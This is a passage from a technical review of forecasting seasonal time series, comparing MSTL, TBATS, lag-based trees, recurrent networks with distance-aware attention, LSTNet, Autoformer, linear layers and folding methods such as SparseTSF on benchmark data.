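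2. It estimates the weekly pattern from what is left and subtracts that too.
3. It adds the daily pattern back, estimates it again without the weekly one, and then does the same for the week.
4. It takes the trend from the last round, and whatever remains is the remainder.

MSTL starts with the shortest period because the daily pattern repeats within each week, so estimating the weekly pattern first would absorb the daily one. A setting for each period controls how quickly its pattern can change, if at all. MSTL ignores any period longer than half the series.

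To forecast the bank's calls, OTexts copies the latest daily and weekly patterns forward and forecasts the rest with exponential smoothing. Copying the patterns is a seasonal naive forecast, but because they are smoothed, it carries forward less noise than copying the raw calls. The method still needs 169 values for the daily pattern and 845 for the weekly one, 1,014 in all.

Bandara and colleagues tested how well several methods recover patterns they had built into simulated series. One test used three years of daily data with a fixed yearly pattern and noise 0.6 times as large as the pattern. MSTL's typical error for the yearly pattern was 0.36, about what averaging three noisy values for each date should give ($0.6/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.35$). Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook that uses sine and cosine terms, had an error of 0.09. The simulated pattern was a sum of five pairs of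 waves, which favours Prophet.

Other tests gave different rankings. When the patterns changed over time, MSTL recovered the weekly pattern in daily data best, with about half the error of the next method. In hourly data with fixed patterns and the same amount of noise, MSTL's error for the daily pattern was 0.13, against 0.46 for Prophet. These scores measure how well a method separates the parts of a known series, which is easier than forecasting because a smoother can use values on both sides of a date in the middle of the record, while a forecast can use only past values.

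### What TBATS adds

TBATS combines the waves of harmonic regression with the updating of exponential smoothing. *Forecasting time series with complex seasonal patterns using exponential smoothing* (De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder, 2011) describes it as a method for several periods, long periods and periods that are not a whole number of steps. The name stands for trigonometric terms, a Box–Cox transformation (a family that includes logarithms and square roots), ARMA errors, trend and seasonal components. The ARMA errors are the same kind of short-term error as $\eta_t$.

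For each wave, TBATS stores two numbers, its current height $s_t$ and a companion $s^*_t$ that records where it is in its cycle. With $\lambda = 2\pi k/m$, they change at every step as follows:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\cos\lambda + s^*_{t-1}\sin\lambda + \gamma_1 d_t$$
$$s^*_t = -s_{t-1}\sin\lambda + s^*_{t-1}\cos\lambda + \gamma_2 d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the gap between the observed value and the sum of the level, trend and seasonal parts. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are zero, the wave repeats forever, as in harmonic regression. Otherwise each gap changes it slightly. Suppose a wave is at its crest, 10 above the average, and the observed value is 5 higher than the sum of the parts. With $\gamma_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0$, the crest rises to 10.5, and later crests reach the same height until new data change the wave again.

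TBATS needs 28 starting values and four smoothing coefficients for the seasonal parts when it uses the same waves as the harmonic regression for the bank. But *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* notes that TBATS can be slow and cannot include outside predictors such as temperature, which is a serious limitation for electricity demand.

| Method | Seasonal values to estimate for the bank | Accepts a period of 52.18? | Can the pattern change? |
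|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen lags (169 and 845) | 2 | No | Yes |
| One indicator per phase | 845 | No | No |
| Harmonic regression | 28 | Yes | No |
| MSTL | 1,014 | No | Yes, if the setting allows it |
| TBATS with the same waves | 32 | Yes | Yes |

### Chosen lags in regression trees

Nonlinear models can also use lagged values as inputs. A *regression tree* sorts past cases into groups using yes-or-no tests on the inputs, such as whether the last value was below 7.5. Its forecast is the average outcome in the group the new case falls into.

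*Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) uses an artificial quarterly series that repeats 5, 5, 5, 10 to show why the choice of lag matters. A 10 is always followed by a 5, but a 5 is followed by another 5 two times out of three and by a 10 otherwise. A tree that uses only lag 1 therefore predicts the average, about 6.7, after every 5 and never forecasts the peak. Lag 2 or lag 3 alone has the same problem. Lag 4 always equals the value to be predicted, so a tree that uses it forecasts the series perfectly.

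Several short lags can sometimes replace the seasonal one. In this series, a 10 always follows three fives in a row, so lags 1, 2 and 3 together identify the quarter. A linear regression could use them too, because any four consecutive values add up to 25.

Martínez and Frías then forecast the next eight quarters of 24,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition. They measured accuracy with MASE, which is the average absolute error of the forecasts divided by the average absolute error of predicting each historical value by copying the same quarter of the previous year. Lower scores are better.

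| Method | Lags | Mean MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 1 | 1.582 |
| Single tree | 1–2 | 1.470 |
| Single tree | 1–3 | 1.397 |
| Single tree | 1–4 | 1.344 |
| Random forest (average of 500 trees) | 1–4 | 1.203 |
| ARIMA | chosen automatically | 1.165 |
| Exponential smoothing | not applicable | 1.161 |

Adding lag 4 reduced the error by about 4 per cent, less than adding lag 2 did. This probably understates the value of a lag that matches the period of a strongly seasonal series, since lags 1 to 3 already capture part of the pattern and some quarterly series have little seasonality. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of lag 4, because the method handles trends by subtracting the mean of the lagged values from the value to be predicted, and that mean covers a whole year only when there are four lags.

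The statistical models still did better than the tree-based models on these data. On the M4 yearly series, which have no season within the year, random forests had beaten both statistical models.

For seasonal series, Martínez and Frías recommend using every lag from 1 to the length of the period. That works for quarterly and monthly data, but the bank's weekly period would require 845 inputs, so a forecaster may prefer to pick a few lags.

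### Recent values or long averages?

A lag picks up recent changes in the pattern but copies the noise in a single past value. Sine and cosine terms average the noise over the whole record but are slow to reflect a change. Suppose the noise in the bank's calls has a standard deviation of 15, and a new mailing permanently raises calls on Monday mornings. A week later, copying last Monday's value has an expected squared error of $2 \times 15^2$, or 450. A pattern fitted to many earlier weeks has an error of about $15^2$ plus the square of the rise. If the rise is 10 calls, this error is 325, and the fitted pattern is more accurate. If the rise is 20 calls, the error is 625, and copying is more accurate. The two methods have equal errors when the rise equals the standard deviation of the noise.

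Barrow (2016), in *Forecasting intraday call arrivals using the seasonal moving average method*, tested averages of different lengths on the first 12 weeks of the bank series, evaluating them on the last three. The average absolute error was almost the same when averaging the same interval over two past weeks (15.16 calls) as over five (15.26 calls). With a fixed pattern and independent noise, using five weeks instead of two should have reduced the typical error by about 11 per cent. Changes in call volumes from week to week probably cancelled this benefit. At a British bank, averages of five, ten and fifteen weeks also performed almost equally well.

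Even so, these averages are hard to beat for forecasts several days ahead. Taylor (2008), in *A Comparison of Univariate Time Series Methods for Forecasting Intraday Arrivals*, compared methods on five series of calls to a British bank. Barrow reports that ARIMA and exponential smoothing models with both a daily and a weekly period did well up to about three days ahead, but a simple average over past weeks was best beyond that. In Barrow's test on the North American bank, the exponential smoothing model with both periods forecast poorly more than an hour ahead, which he links to its large number of starting values.

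Barrow also combined the two kinds of information by using a small neural network to predict the five-week average's next errors from its latest ones. Up to about two and a half hours ahead, this reduced the average error from 15.54 to 13.31 calls. Between ten and fourteen hours ahead, it made almost no difference (15.17 against 15.05). A linear autoregression in place of the network made the forecasts slightly worse overall, so the gain depended on how the model used the recent errors.

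## Can a recurrent network with attention find pseudo-periods?

In most of the methods so far, the forecaster supplies the period or picks the lags. In 2017 Cinar and colleagues, who proposed the definition of a pseudo-period given earlier, tried to make a neural network learn the useful lags from data. Their network learned to rely on readings from one day and one week earlier, but only after they gave it a separate parameter for each distance into the past. On strongly periodic data, the gain in accuracy was small. Researchers have since moved on to other networks, but the experiments still show how hard it is to tell whether a model uses a pseudo-period.

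### Encoder, decoder and attention

A *recurrent network* reads a series one value at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which it updates at every step. Cinar and colleagues joined two such networks. The *encoder* reads the history $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and computes a hidden state for each input,

$$h_j = f(x_j, h_{j-1})$$

where $f$ is a function whose coefficients the network learns from training examples. The *decoder* then makes the forecasts $y_1, \dots, y_{T'}$ one at a time, and each forecast enters the calculation of the next.

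In the simplest design, the decoder receives only the encoder's last hidden state. With a history of 96 readings, anything the decoder needs from reading 13 has to persist through 83 further updates. This is hard to learn because training adjusts each coefficient according to its effect on the forecast error, and the effect of an early input usually shrinks with every step. If 95 per cent of the effect remains after each step, only 1.4 per cent remains after 83. This shrinkage is called the *vanishing gradient* problem. Cinar and colleagues used LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which reduce it with *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep.

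Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, dealt with the same bottleneck in translation, where one hidden state had to hold a whole sentence. They gave the decoder access to all of the encoder's hidden states through a mechanism called *attention*. For output $i$, the network gives each input $j$ a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the hidden states:

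$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Here $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's hidden state just before output $i$, and the function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The network learns the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $v$ along with its other parameters. If three inputs have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, and the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weighted average $c_i$, called the *context vector*, then goes into the decoder.

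Attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8 for translation networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Bahdanau and colleagues also had the encoder read each sentence in both directions, so that $h_j$ describes both the word at position $j$ and the words around it. Cinar and colleagues did the same, which matters when interpreting their attention weights.

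### Matching content without measuring distance

The score compares the decoder's current state with the encoder's representation of the input around $j$. It has no term for the distance between $i$ and $j$. This suits translation, because the right word to translate is the one with the right meaning, wherever it is in the sentence. When the network of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "European Economic Area" into French, it matched "zone" with "Area", two words further on.

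In forecasting, the distance between a past reading and the target is often the most useful thing to know. Suppose demand is at the same level and rising at the same rate at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon. If the encoder's hidden states for the two readings are identical, they get the same score, and attention cannot favour the one exactly 24 hours before the target. An encoder could in principle learn to count steps and store the count in its hidden state, but nothing in the attention formula makes this easier.

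In an early version of their work, Cinar and colleagues checked whether a recurrent network with attention would find the pseudo-periods. They used Polish electricity demand from 2002 to 2012, in two-hour steps, and daily maximum temperatures in Poland from 2002 to 2014. For demand, attention put more weight on recent readings and had no peak at one day. For temperature, it spread the weight almost evenly over the full year and a half of history. Adding attention barely changed the forecast error on either series.

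They also tried giving the encoder the position of each input, from 1 to $T$, alongside its value. The network did not learn to use these positions, although they should be enough to work out distances because the forecasts always start right after position $T$. The mean squared error on electricity demand rose from 0.039 to 0.053, and the highest weights moved to the oldest inputs, which matched neither the daily nor the weekly cycle.

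### A learned weight for each distance

Cinar and colleagues then built distance into the score. Output $i$ lies $T+i-j$ steps after input $j$, and the network learns one number $\pi_l$ for each distance $l$ from 1 to $T$. It multiplies the hidden state by this number before scoring it:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh\!\left(W s_{i-1} + U(\pi_{T+i-j}\, h_j)\right)$$

For Polish demand, $T = 96$ and the network forecasts four steps, or eight hours. A day is 12 steps, so the input from one day before output $i$ satisfies $96 + i - j = 12$, which gives $j = 84 + i$. A week is 84 steps, so the input from one week before is at $j = 12 + i$.

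| Output | Time after the last reading | Day-old input | Week-old input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 85 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 86 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 hours | 87 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 88 | 16 |

The four outputs use different day-old inputs but share $\pi_{12}$, so every forecast in the training data helps estimate it. The same applies to $\pi_{84}$ for week-old inputs.

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, with $W s_{i-1} = 0$, $U = 1$ and $v = 4$, and the inputs 11 and 12 steps back both have $h = 0.5$. Content attention gives them equal weight. If $\pi_{11} = 0.2$ and $\pi_{12} = 2$, their scores become $4\tanh(0.1) = 0.40$ and $4\tanh(1) = 3.05$, and the input 12 steps (one day) back gets 14 times as much weight as the input 11 steps back.

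But $\pi$ doesn't control the attention weight directly. If both hidden states are −0.5 instead, the scores are −3.05 and −0.40, and the day-old input gets one fourteenth of its neighbour's weight. A real hidden state has many coordinates, and the network can learn values of $W$, $U$ and $v$ that avoid such reversals. Adding a learned number to the score would be simpler, because this would multiply the weight before rescaling by the same factor whatever the hidden state.

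A more flexible version has a separate weight for each coordinate of the hidden state at each distance. If the encoder uses 100 coordinates in each direction, it has 200 × 96, or 19,200, distance weights, compared with 96 in the scalar version. The network could, for example, take the level of demand mainly from the day before and its direction of change mainly from the latest reading.

When there are several series, such as temperature and humidity, both versions calculate attention separately for each series and join the resulting context vectors, so each series can have its own pseudo-periods. Cinar and colleagues also tried a joint version, which combines the hidden states of all the series at each time step into one vector and applies attention once. It keeps a distance weight for every coordinate of every series, but all the series share one attention weight at each time step.

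### Results on six series

Cinar and colleagues compared the two single-series versions against content attention, ARIMA and a random forest. The forecast horizons ranged from half an hour for server load to a week for the two daily temperature series. The slides *News Recommendation and Time Series Forecasting* (Cinar, 2020) list the mean squared errors.

| Series | Step | History | Content attention | Scalar weights | Per-coordinate weights | ARIMA | Random forest |
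|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish electricity demand | 2 hours | 8 days | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.623 | 0.053 |
| Polish daily temperature | 1 day | 548 days | 0.166 | 0.152 | 0.162 | 0.213 | 0.156 |
| Server load | 5 minutes | 6 hours | 0.642 | 0.475 | 0.540 | 1.677 | 0.779 |
| Benzene in city air | 1 hour | 8 days | 0.282 | 0.257 | 0.250 | 0.546 | 0.299 |
| Temperature, from an ozone dataset | 1 day | 548 days | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.275 | 0.331 | 0.305 |
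| Humidity, from an appliance-energy dataset | 10 minutes | 36 hours | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Scalar distance weights lowered the error of content attention on five of the six series. On humidity, the weights raised the error, and ARIMA and the random forest did better than every network. On Polish temperature, the random forest's error was not significantly higher than the best network's.

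The gains in the table aren't largest where the pseudo-periods are strongest, as would be expected if pseudo-periods caused them. Error fell by only 6 per cent on Polish demand, which has the clear daily and weekly peaks that motivated the method. It fell most, by 26 per cent, on server load, where the history covers just six hours. The network had no day-old reading to use there, so this gain isn't evidence that it found a daily pattern. The network may have found shorter cycles, or the distance weights may have helped it to weight recent values better.

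The server-load figure also depends on the version chosen. Cinar and colleagues used validation data to choose between the scalar and per-coordinate versions, and for server load they selected the per-coordinate one. A forecaster who followed the same procedure would have obtained an error of 0.540, a reduction of 16 per cent, rather than 0.475.

With four input variables, the best version for each dataset had a lower error than content attention, by 24 per cent for benzene, 18 per cent for the ozone data and 17 per cent for humidity. The joint version did best in validation every time, but it was the best of the three versions only for the ozone data. The extra variables helped these networks little. The lowest error for benzene rose from 0.250 with one variable to 0.268 with four. Only the humidity error fell, from 0.027 to 0.024, and it was still higher than the 0.021 of ARIMA with humidity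 alone.

### Reading the attention weights

A plot of attention weights for Polish demand gives the clearest evidence that the new network found pseudo-periods. Cinar and colleagues averaged the weights over all test examples and all four outputs. The per-coordinate version gave high weights to two groups of four inputs, one a day before the forecasts (inputs 85 to 88) and the other a week before (inputs 13 to 16). With content attention, the weights rose towards the most recent readings and had no peak at one day or one week.

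The average doesn't show which inputs each output used. The plot would have four high points if each output relied on the input exactly 12 steps before it, but also if every output used all four inputs equally. Plotting each output's weights separately against distance would distinguish these cases.

A more serious difficulty is that a network can use a day-old value without giving it a high attention weight. The weights apply to hidden states, and the hidden state at input 96 can carry information from input 85. Content attention had no daily peak, yet its error on Polish demand was only 0.002 higher than that of the scalar version, so it probably used the daily pattern in some way. Cinar, Gaussier and colleagues, in the March 2017 talk *Time Series Forecasting using RNNs*, accordingly describe attention weights as an "(indirect) indication" of whether a network captures periods.

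A more direct test would be to alter the day-old readings, for instance by replacing them with readings from another day, and measure how much the forecasts change. The forecasts should get worse if the network depends on those readings and barely change otherwise.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The paper reports results "with the minimum MSE on the test set", where MSE is the mean squared error. Test data are meant to estimate accuracy on new data, so using them to choose which result to report makes a model look better than it is. If the test errors from several training runs of the same network have a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of five runs will be about 0.0023 below the average, which is more than the difference between content attention and the scalar version on Polish demand. If Cinar and colleagues treated all the networks alike, the selection does not favour one network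 over another by design, but it makes small differences less reliable. It also favours networks over ARIMA, because refitting ARIMA to the same data gives the same result.

They tested the differences with a paired t-test at the 5 per cent level, and even the small gain on Polish demand was significant. The usual form of the test assumes that errors are independent, but forecasts made a few hours apart tend to have similar errors because an unusually cold day affects all of them. The test therefore probably overstates how certain the differences are.

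ARIMA does surprisingly badly on Polish demand. Its error of 0.623 is about 18 times that of content attention and 12 times that of the random forest. Seasonal ARIMA has terms for this kind of repetition, and periods of 12 and 84 steps are both short enough for standard software. Cinar and colleagues cite Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic ARIMA program, which includes seasonal terms only if the user supplies the period. They may have run it without one. That would explain the result, but it would also mean they compared a network built to find periods with a model without seasonal terms.

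The comparison also lacks a seasonal naive forecast, which would copy the value from a week earlier. If the demand values had a variance of 1, this forecast would have a lower error than ARIMA whenever the weekly autocorrelation was above 0.69, but it would need an autocorrelation above 0.98 to match the networks. The networks therefore probably learned more than copying, but the published figures don't show how much more.

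The formula also mishandles inputs more than $T$ steps before the output. For the fourth forecast of Polish demand, inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 99, 98 and 97 steps back, but the network has weights only for distances up to 96. The formula in Cinar's slides sets the scores of these inputs to zero, which still gives them some weight because $\exp(0) = 1$. If the other 93 inputs all had scores of −2, these three would receive 19 per cent of the total weight. Giving them no weight would require a score of minus infinity. The effect is probably small, since at most three of the 96 inputs are out of range for Polish demand and at most six of the 548 for the daily temperature series.

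### Gaps in the record

In 2018 the group published an extension for series with missing values. Forecasters often fill gaps by *interpolation*, which draws a line between the readings on either side. With a recurrent network they can also use *padding*, which repeats the last hidden state until new readings arrive. In the early experiments, linear interpolation tended to give lower forecast errors than padding. Either way, the network treats filled-in values like real ones. When Cinar and colleagues removed 15 per cent of the Polish temperatures, content attention put some of its highest weights on a gap between eight and twelve months before the forecast.

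Their extension makes attention depend on whether a value is missing. In one version, designed for padding, the network multiplies the score of a missing input by

$$\exp(-\mu(j - j_{\text{last}}))$$

where $j_{\text{last}}$ is the position of the last real reading and $\mu$ is a number that the network learns. The other version, designed for interpolation, divides each gap into three equal parts and learns an adjustment for each. Values in the middle of a gap are usually the least reliable, because they are furthest from a real reading on either side.

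In 11 of 15 test cases with different amounts of missing data, the version with three parts put less weight on missing values than content attention did. Across all 15 cases, it put an average of 48 per cent less weight on them. Its advantage in accuracy also tended to grow as more values went missing. For a daily pattern, the lower weight could stop the network from relying on a value from the day before that was not measured.

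The decay formula has the same weakness as the distance weights, because it shrinks scores towards zero. With $\mu = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the score of the fourth missing value in a gap by 0.135. A score of 2 becomes 0.27, and its exponential falls from 7.39 to 1.31, as intended. But a score of −2 becomes −0.27, and its exponential rises from 0.14 to 0.76, so the unreliable value gains weight.

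Choi, Bianchi and colleagues later took another approach to missing data in Dilated Recurrent Attention Networks. They stacked several recurrent networks whose internal connections span different numbers of steps, so the model combines information from several time scales instead of depending only on connections between neighbouring steps.

### Fixed connections

When the forecaster already knows the period, the network doesn't have to find it. Lai, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*, built this idea into a model called LSTNet. It contains an ordinary recurrent network and a second one that connects each hidden state to the one $p$ steps earlier:

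$$h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-p} + u_t \odot c_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The gate $u_t$ sets how much of the old state to replace, and $c_t$ is the proposed new content, which depends on the current input and the state $p$ steps back. For hourly electricity and traffic data, Lai and colleagues set $p$ to 24, so the state at nine in the morning depends directly on the state at nine the day before. Information from a week ago reaches the present through seven connections instead of 168. If each connection preserves 95 per cent of an effect, about 70 per cent remains after seven connections and about 0.02 per cent after 168.

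LSTNet uses the last $p$ of these states, one for each hour of the day. It also has a layer that detects short local patterns, and it adds the forecast of a linear autoregression to the network's output. Lai and colleagues tested it on four datasets and measured errors relative to the overall spread of the values. They also tested a version that replaced the fixed connections with content attention. The table gives the errors at a horizon of 24 steps.

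| Method | Electricity | Traffic | Solar power | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 0.1054 | 0.6293 | 0.8699 | 0.0445 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.1295 | 0.5633 | 0.4852 | 0.0626 |
| LSTNet with fixed connections | 0.1007 | 0.4973 | 0.4643 | 0.0449 |
| LSTNet with attention | 0.1059 | 0.5300 | 0.4403 | 0.0590 |

On electricity, the error of LSTNet with fixed connections was 22 per cent lower than the ordinary recurrent network's, but only 4 per cent lower than the linear autoregression's. The autoregression could use up to 512 past hours, enough to include the values from a day and a week earlier. On traffic, LSTNet's error was 12 per cent lower than the recurrent network's and 21 per cent lower than the autoregression's. In an example from one road sensor, LSTNet forecast different daily patterns for weekdays and weekends, while a linear model for all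 the sensors together mostly repeated the pattern of the day before.

Fixed connections beat attention in seven of eight comparisons, which covered electricity and traffic at four horizons each. This fits the finding of Cinar and colleagues that content attention makes poor use of known distances. On solar power, attention was better at three of the four horizons. But a day in that data is 144 ten-minute steps, and Lai and colleagues tried values of $p$ only up to 64, so LSTNet never had a direct connection to the same time the day before. On exchange rates, which have no clear repetition, linear autoregression did slightly better than either version.

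Lai and colleagues also removed one part of the model at a time. Removing the linear autoregression reduced accuracy the most on most of the datasets, while removing the fixed connections reduced it a lot on some datasets but not on others. They think the linear part matters because the scale of the data changes. When one customer's electricity use suddenly rose, the full model's forecasts followed the rise, but those of the model without the linear part did not.

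An even simpler option is to give the network the old values directly. Suilin did this in a Kaggle competition to forecast visits to Wikipedia pages. He first used attention with the same weights for every forecast step, because recalculating them over about two years of daily data would have taken too long. One variant averaged each important past value with its two neighbours to allow for leap years and months of different lengths. Suilin reports in his notes, *How it works*, that removing attention and supplying the values from a quarter, half a year and a year earlier worked slightly better. He could also use a shorter encoder, since the network no longer had to carry those values forward.

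Forecasters can also remove the seasonal pattern before training and add it back to the forecasts. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) does this for every series, citing earlier studies where it made neural networks more accurate, but warns that it may not work when a series is too short or noisy to estimate its pattern. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2019) compares recurrent networks with ARIMA and exponential smoothing on several public collections of series. It concludes that a network can learn seasonality directly if all the series in a collection have similar seasonal patterns, and recommends removing the pattern first if they don't. A network trained on many series uses the same coefficients for all of them, so sales of ice cream and winter coats, which peak at opposite times of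 year, would be hard to learn together.

By then, researchers were already replacing recurrent networks with Transformers, which use attention without passing a hidden state from step to step. A day-old value can therefore affect the forecast directly instead of through a long chain of updates. But in 2019 *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer* found that standard Transformer attention compares single points without regard to the values around them, so an unusual reading can easily distort the result.

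## How do later neural networks build the period into the model?

Since 2021, researchers have tried several ways of building the period directly into a network. Some networks compare the series with shifted copies of itself, some fold it into a table with one row per period, and others learn a typical cycle and subtract it. More recent work changes attention so that the weights depend on phase. A plain linear layer has none of these mechanisms but can still learn seasonal lags, so it is a useful baseline.

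Most of the tests use the same public datasets. Electricity contains the hourly consumption of 321 customers, and Traffic contains hourly readings from 862 road sensors around San Francisco. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly records from two electricity transformers, while ETTm1 and ETTm2 have a reading every 15 minutes. Researchers usually standardise these series, so always predicting the mean would give a mean squared error of roughly 1.

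### Shifted copies of the series

Ordinary Transformer attention scores every pair of time steps, so a history of 96 steps needs 9,216 scores. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autoformer*, used one score per lag instead. In each layer, their network takes a moving average as the trend and subtracts it, which leaves mainly the seasonal part. It then calculates the autocorrelation of that part at every lag $\tau$. For a history of $T$ steps, this is

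$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\,x_{t-\tau}$$

The network keeps the few lags with the highest values, shifts the series by each of them and adds up the copies:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\text{Roll}(x, \tau_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp R(\tau_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp R(\tau_j)}$$

Roll shifts the series by $\tau_i$ steps and moves the values that fall off one end to the other. According to *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025), the number of lags $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the history's length. In the real network, $x$ stands for features it has learned from the series.

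The invented town from earlier had readings of 2, 6, 8, 4, then 3, 5, 9, 3, then 1, 6, 8, 5. If the end of the record wraps round to the beginning, the autocorrelation is 0.89 at both lag 4 and lag 8, far higher than at any other shift. The copies shifted by 4 and 8 therefore get a weight of one half each. The output for the third day is the average of the other two days, which is 2.5, 5.5, 8.5 and 3.5.

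To make a forecast, the network receives the second half of the history followed by placeholders for the future steps. The placeholders are zero for the seasonal part and the historical mean for the trend. The shifted copies bring past values into these future positions, and later layers refine the result.

Autoformer estimates its lags separately for each history, so the user doesn't have to supply a period. But no lag can be longer than the history, so Autoformer can't find a weekly lag in 96 hours of data. Values shifted past one end of the history wrap round to the other, and they stay in phase only if the history contains a whole number of periods. With 100 hours of data and a daily period, a shift of 24 hours wraps 24 values round, and they land four hours out of phase. On a smooth series, lag 1 can score almost as high as lag 24, in which case the network averages neighbouring values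 as well as values at the same phase.

Wu and colleagues reported a 38 per cent improvement over earlier models on six benchmarks. Within two years, a much simpler model did about as well on the most strongly periodic data.

### What a single linear layer can learn

A *linear layer* calculates each forecast as a weighted sum of the values in the history:

$$\hat{y}_i = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,x_j$$

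Each weight $w_{ij}$ applies to one fixed lag, $T+i-j$, so the layer has the distance built in, unlike content attention. Training only has to determine which weights should be large.

With 96 hours of history, lag 24 is input 73 for the first output, input 74 for the second, and so on. On a grid of the weights with inputs along one side and outputs along the other, weights at the same lag form a diagonal stripe. *SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) plots this grid for a linear layer trained on ETTh1, and the stripes are evenly spaced. For a daily cycle in hourly data, the stripes are 24 steps apart. For output 30, the value at lag 24 is still in the future, so the large weights should be at lags 48, 72, 96 and 120.

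Suppose values at the same hour on any two days have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example of an exact daily pattern with noise. Each output has four useful inputs at its own phase. If the layer uses only these, the best weight for each is $0.8/(1 + 3 \times 0.8)$, or 0.235. The expected squared error is then $0.25\sigma^2$, compared with $0.40\sigma^2$ for copying one day.

DLinear, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, has two such layers. It splits the history into a moving average and a remainder, applies a linear layer to each and adds the results. A moving average is also linear, so the whole model is still one weighted sum of the inputs, which a single layer could learn. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CycleNet* with 336 steps of history. Averaged over four horizons, DLinear and a single linear layer had the same error on Electricity (0.167) and on Traffic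 (0.434).

With a linear layer, the user chooses only the length of the history, and training finds the period. If the history is too short, it doesn't include the seasonal lag. For a target $i$ hours ahead, a 96-hour history contains lags from $i$ to $i+95$, so it includes the weekly lag of 168 only for targets between 73 and 168 hours ahead. This probably explains why, in the CycleNet paper, a linear layer with 96 hours of history forecast the second 96 hours of Traffic better, on average, than the first. Its average error was 0.645 for forecasts of the next 96 hours but only 0.598 for the next 192.

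### Folding the series into a table

If the period is known, we can write the series as a table with one row per period. The town's readings become:

| | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Day 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Day 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Values one period apart are now next to each other in the table. A *convolution* slides a small grid of weights across the table and takes a weighted sum at each position. It can therefore compare a value with its neighbours in time and with values at the same time on other days. With hourly data and a daily period, a three-by-three grid covers the values 1, 23, 24 and 25 hours away in both directions. A filter on the unfolded series would have to be 51 steps long to cover the same values.

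Wu et al. (2023), in *TimesNet*, applied this idea with a convolutional network of a type used for images. TimesNet looks for several periods at once, folds the series by each of them and combines the results. (*Time Series Foundation Models and Deep Learning Architectures* (2024) describes the table with the phases running down the side, but turning it round changes nothing.)

TimesNet estimates the periods with a Fourier transform. As in a periodogram, it measures the strength of each wave, and it keeps the strongest few. If a wave has $f_i$ cycles in $T$ steps, its period is

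$$p_i = \left\lceil \frac{T}{f_i} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Wu, Yao and colleagues, in *Peri-midFormer*, a 2024 model that follows TimesNet on this point, give the formula.

Rounding can easily give the table rows of the wrong length. Ninety-six hours contain exactly four days, so the daily period comes out as 24. With 100 hours, the wave closest to a daily cycle also has four cycles, but its period is 25. Each row then starts one hour later in the day than the row above, so the fourth row is three hours out of step with the first. With 512 hours, the closest wave has 21 cycles and a period of 24.4 hours, which becomes 25 if rounded up and 24 if rounded to the nearest whole number. Folding also separates consecutive values, such as 11 p.m. at the end of one row and midnight at the start of the next.

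SparseTSF avoids these errors by asking the user for the period $p$. It subtracts the mean of the history, folds the series into $n = T/p$ rows and forecasts each column separately, using the same weights for every column:

$$\hat{y}_{r,\phi} = \sum_{s=1}^{n} a_{rs}\,x_{s,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is the phase, $s$ is a past row and $r$ is a future row. For the town, suppose the weights for forecasting the next day are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, from the oldest day to the latest. The night readings are 3, 2 and 4 below the mean of 5, so the next night's forecast is $5 - 0.6 - 0.6 - 2.0 = 1.8$. The same three weights give 5.7, 8.3 and 4.2 for the rest of the day. A full linear layer would need 48 weights for these four forecasts.

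The model so far is a seasonal autoregression that forecasts each phase without using the others. To include them, SparseTSF first adds to each value a learned weighted sum of the values around it, over a window about one period long. For 720 hours of history, a 720-hour horizon and a daily period, the model has $30 \times 30$ weights for the rows and 25 for the window, or 925 in total. A linear layer would have 518,400.

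Lin and colleagues also applied their fold to the input of other models. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 hours.

| Base model | ETTh1, no fold | ETTh1, folded | ETTh2, no fold | ETTh2, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.418 | 0.394 | 0.330 | 0.316 |
| Recurrent network | 0.519 | 0.410 | 0.365 | 0.348 |
| Transformer | 0.728 | 0.446 | 0.388 | 0.372 |

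The models that did worst without folding gained the most from it, perhaps partly for reasons that have little to do with the period. Folding cuts a sequence of 720 steps to 30, which makes the task much easier for a recurrent network. It also removes most of the weights that a linear layer could overfit.

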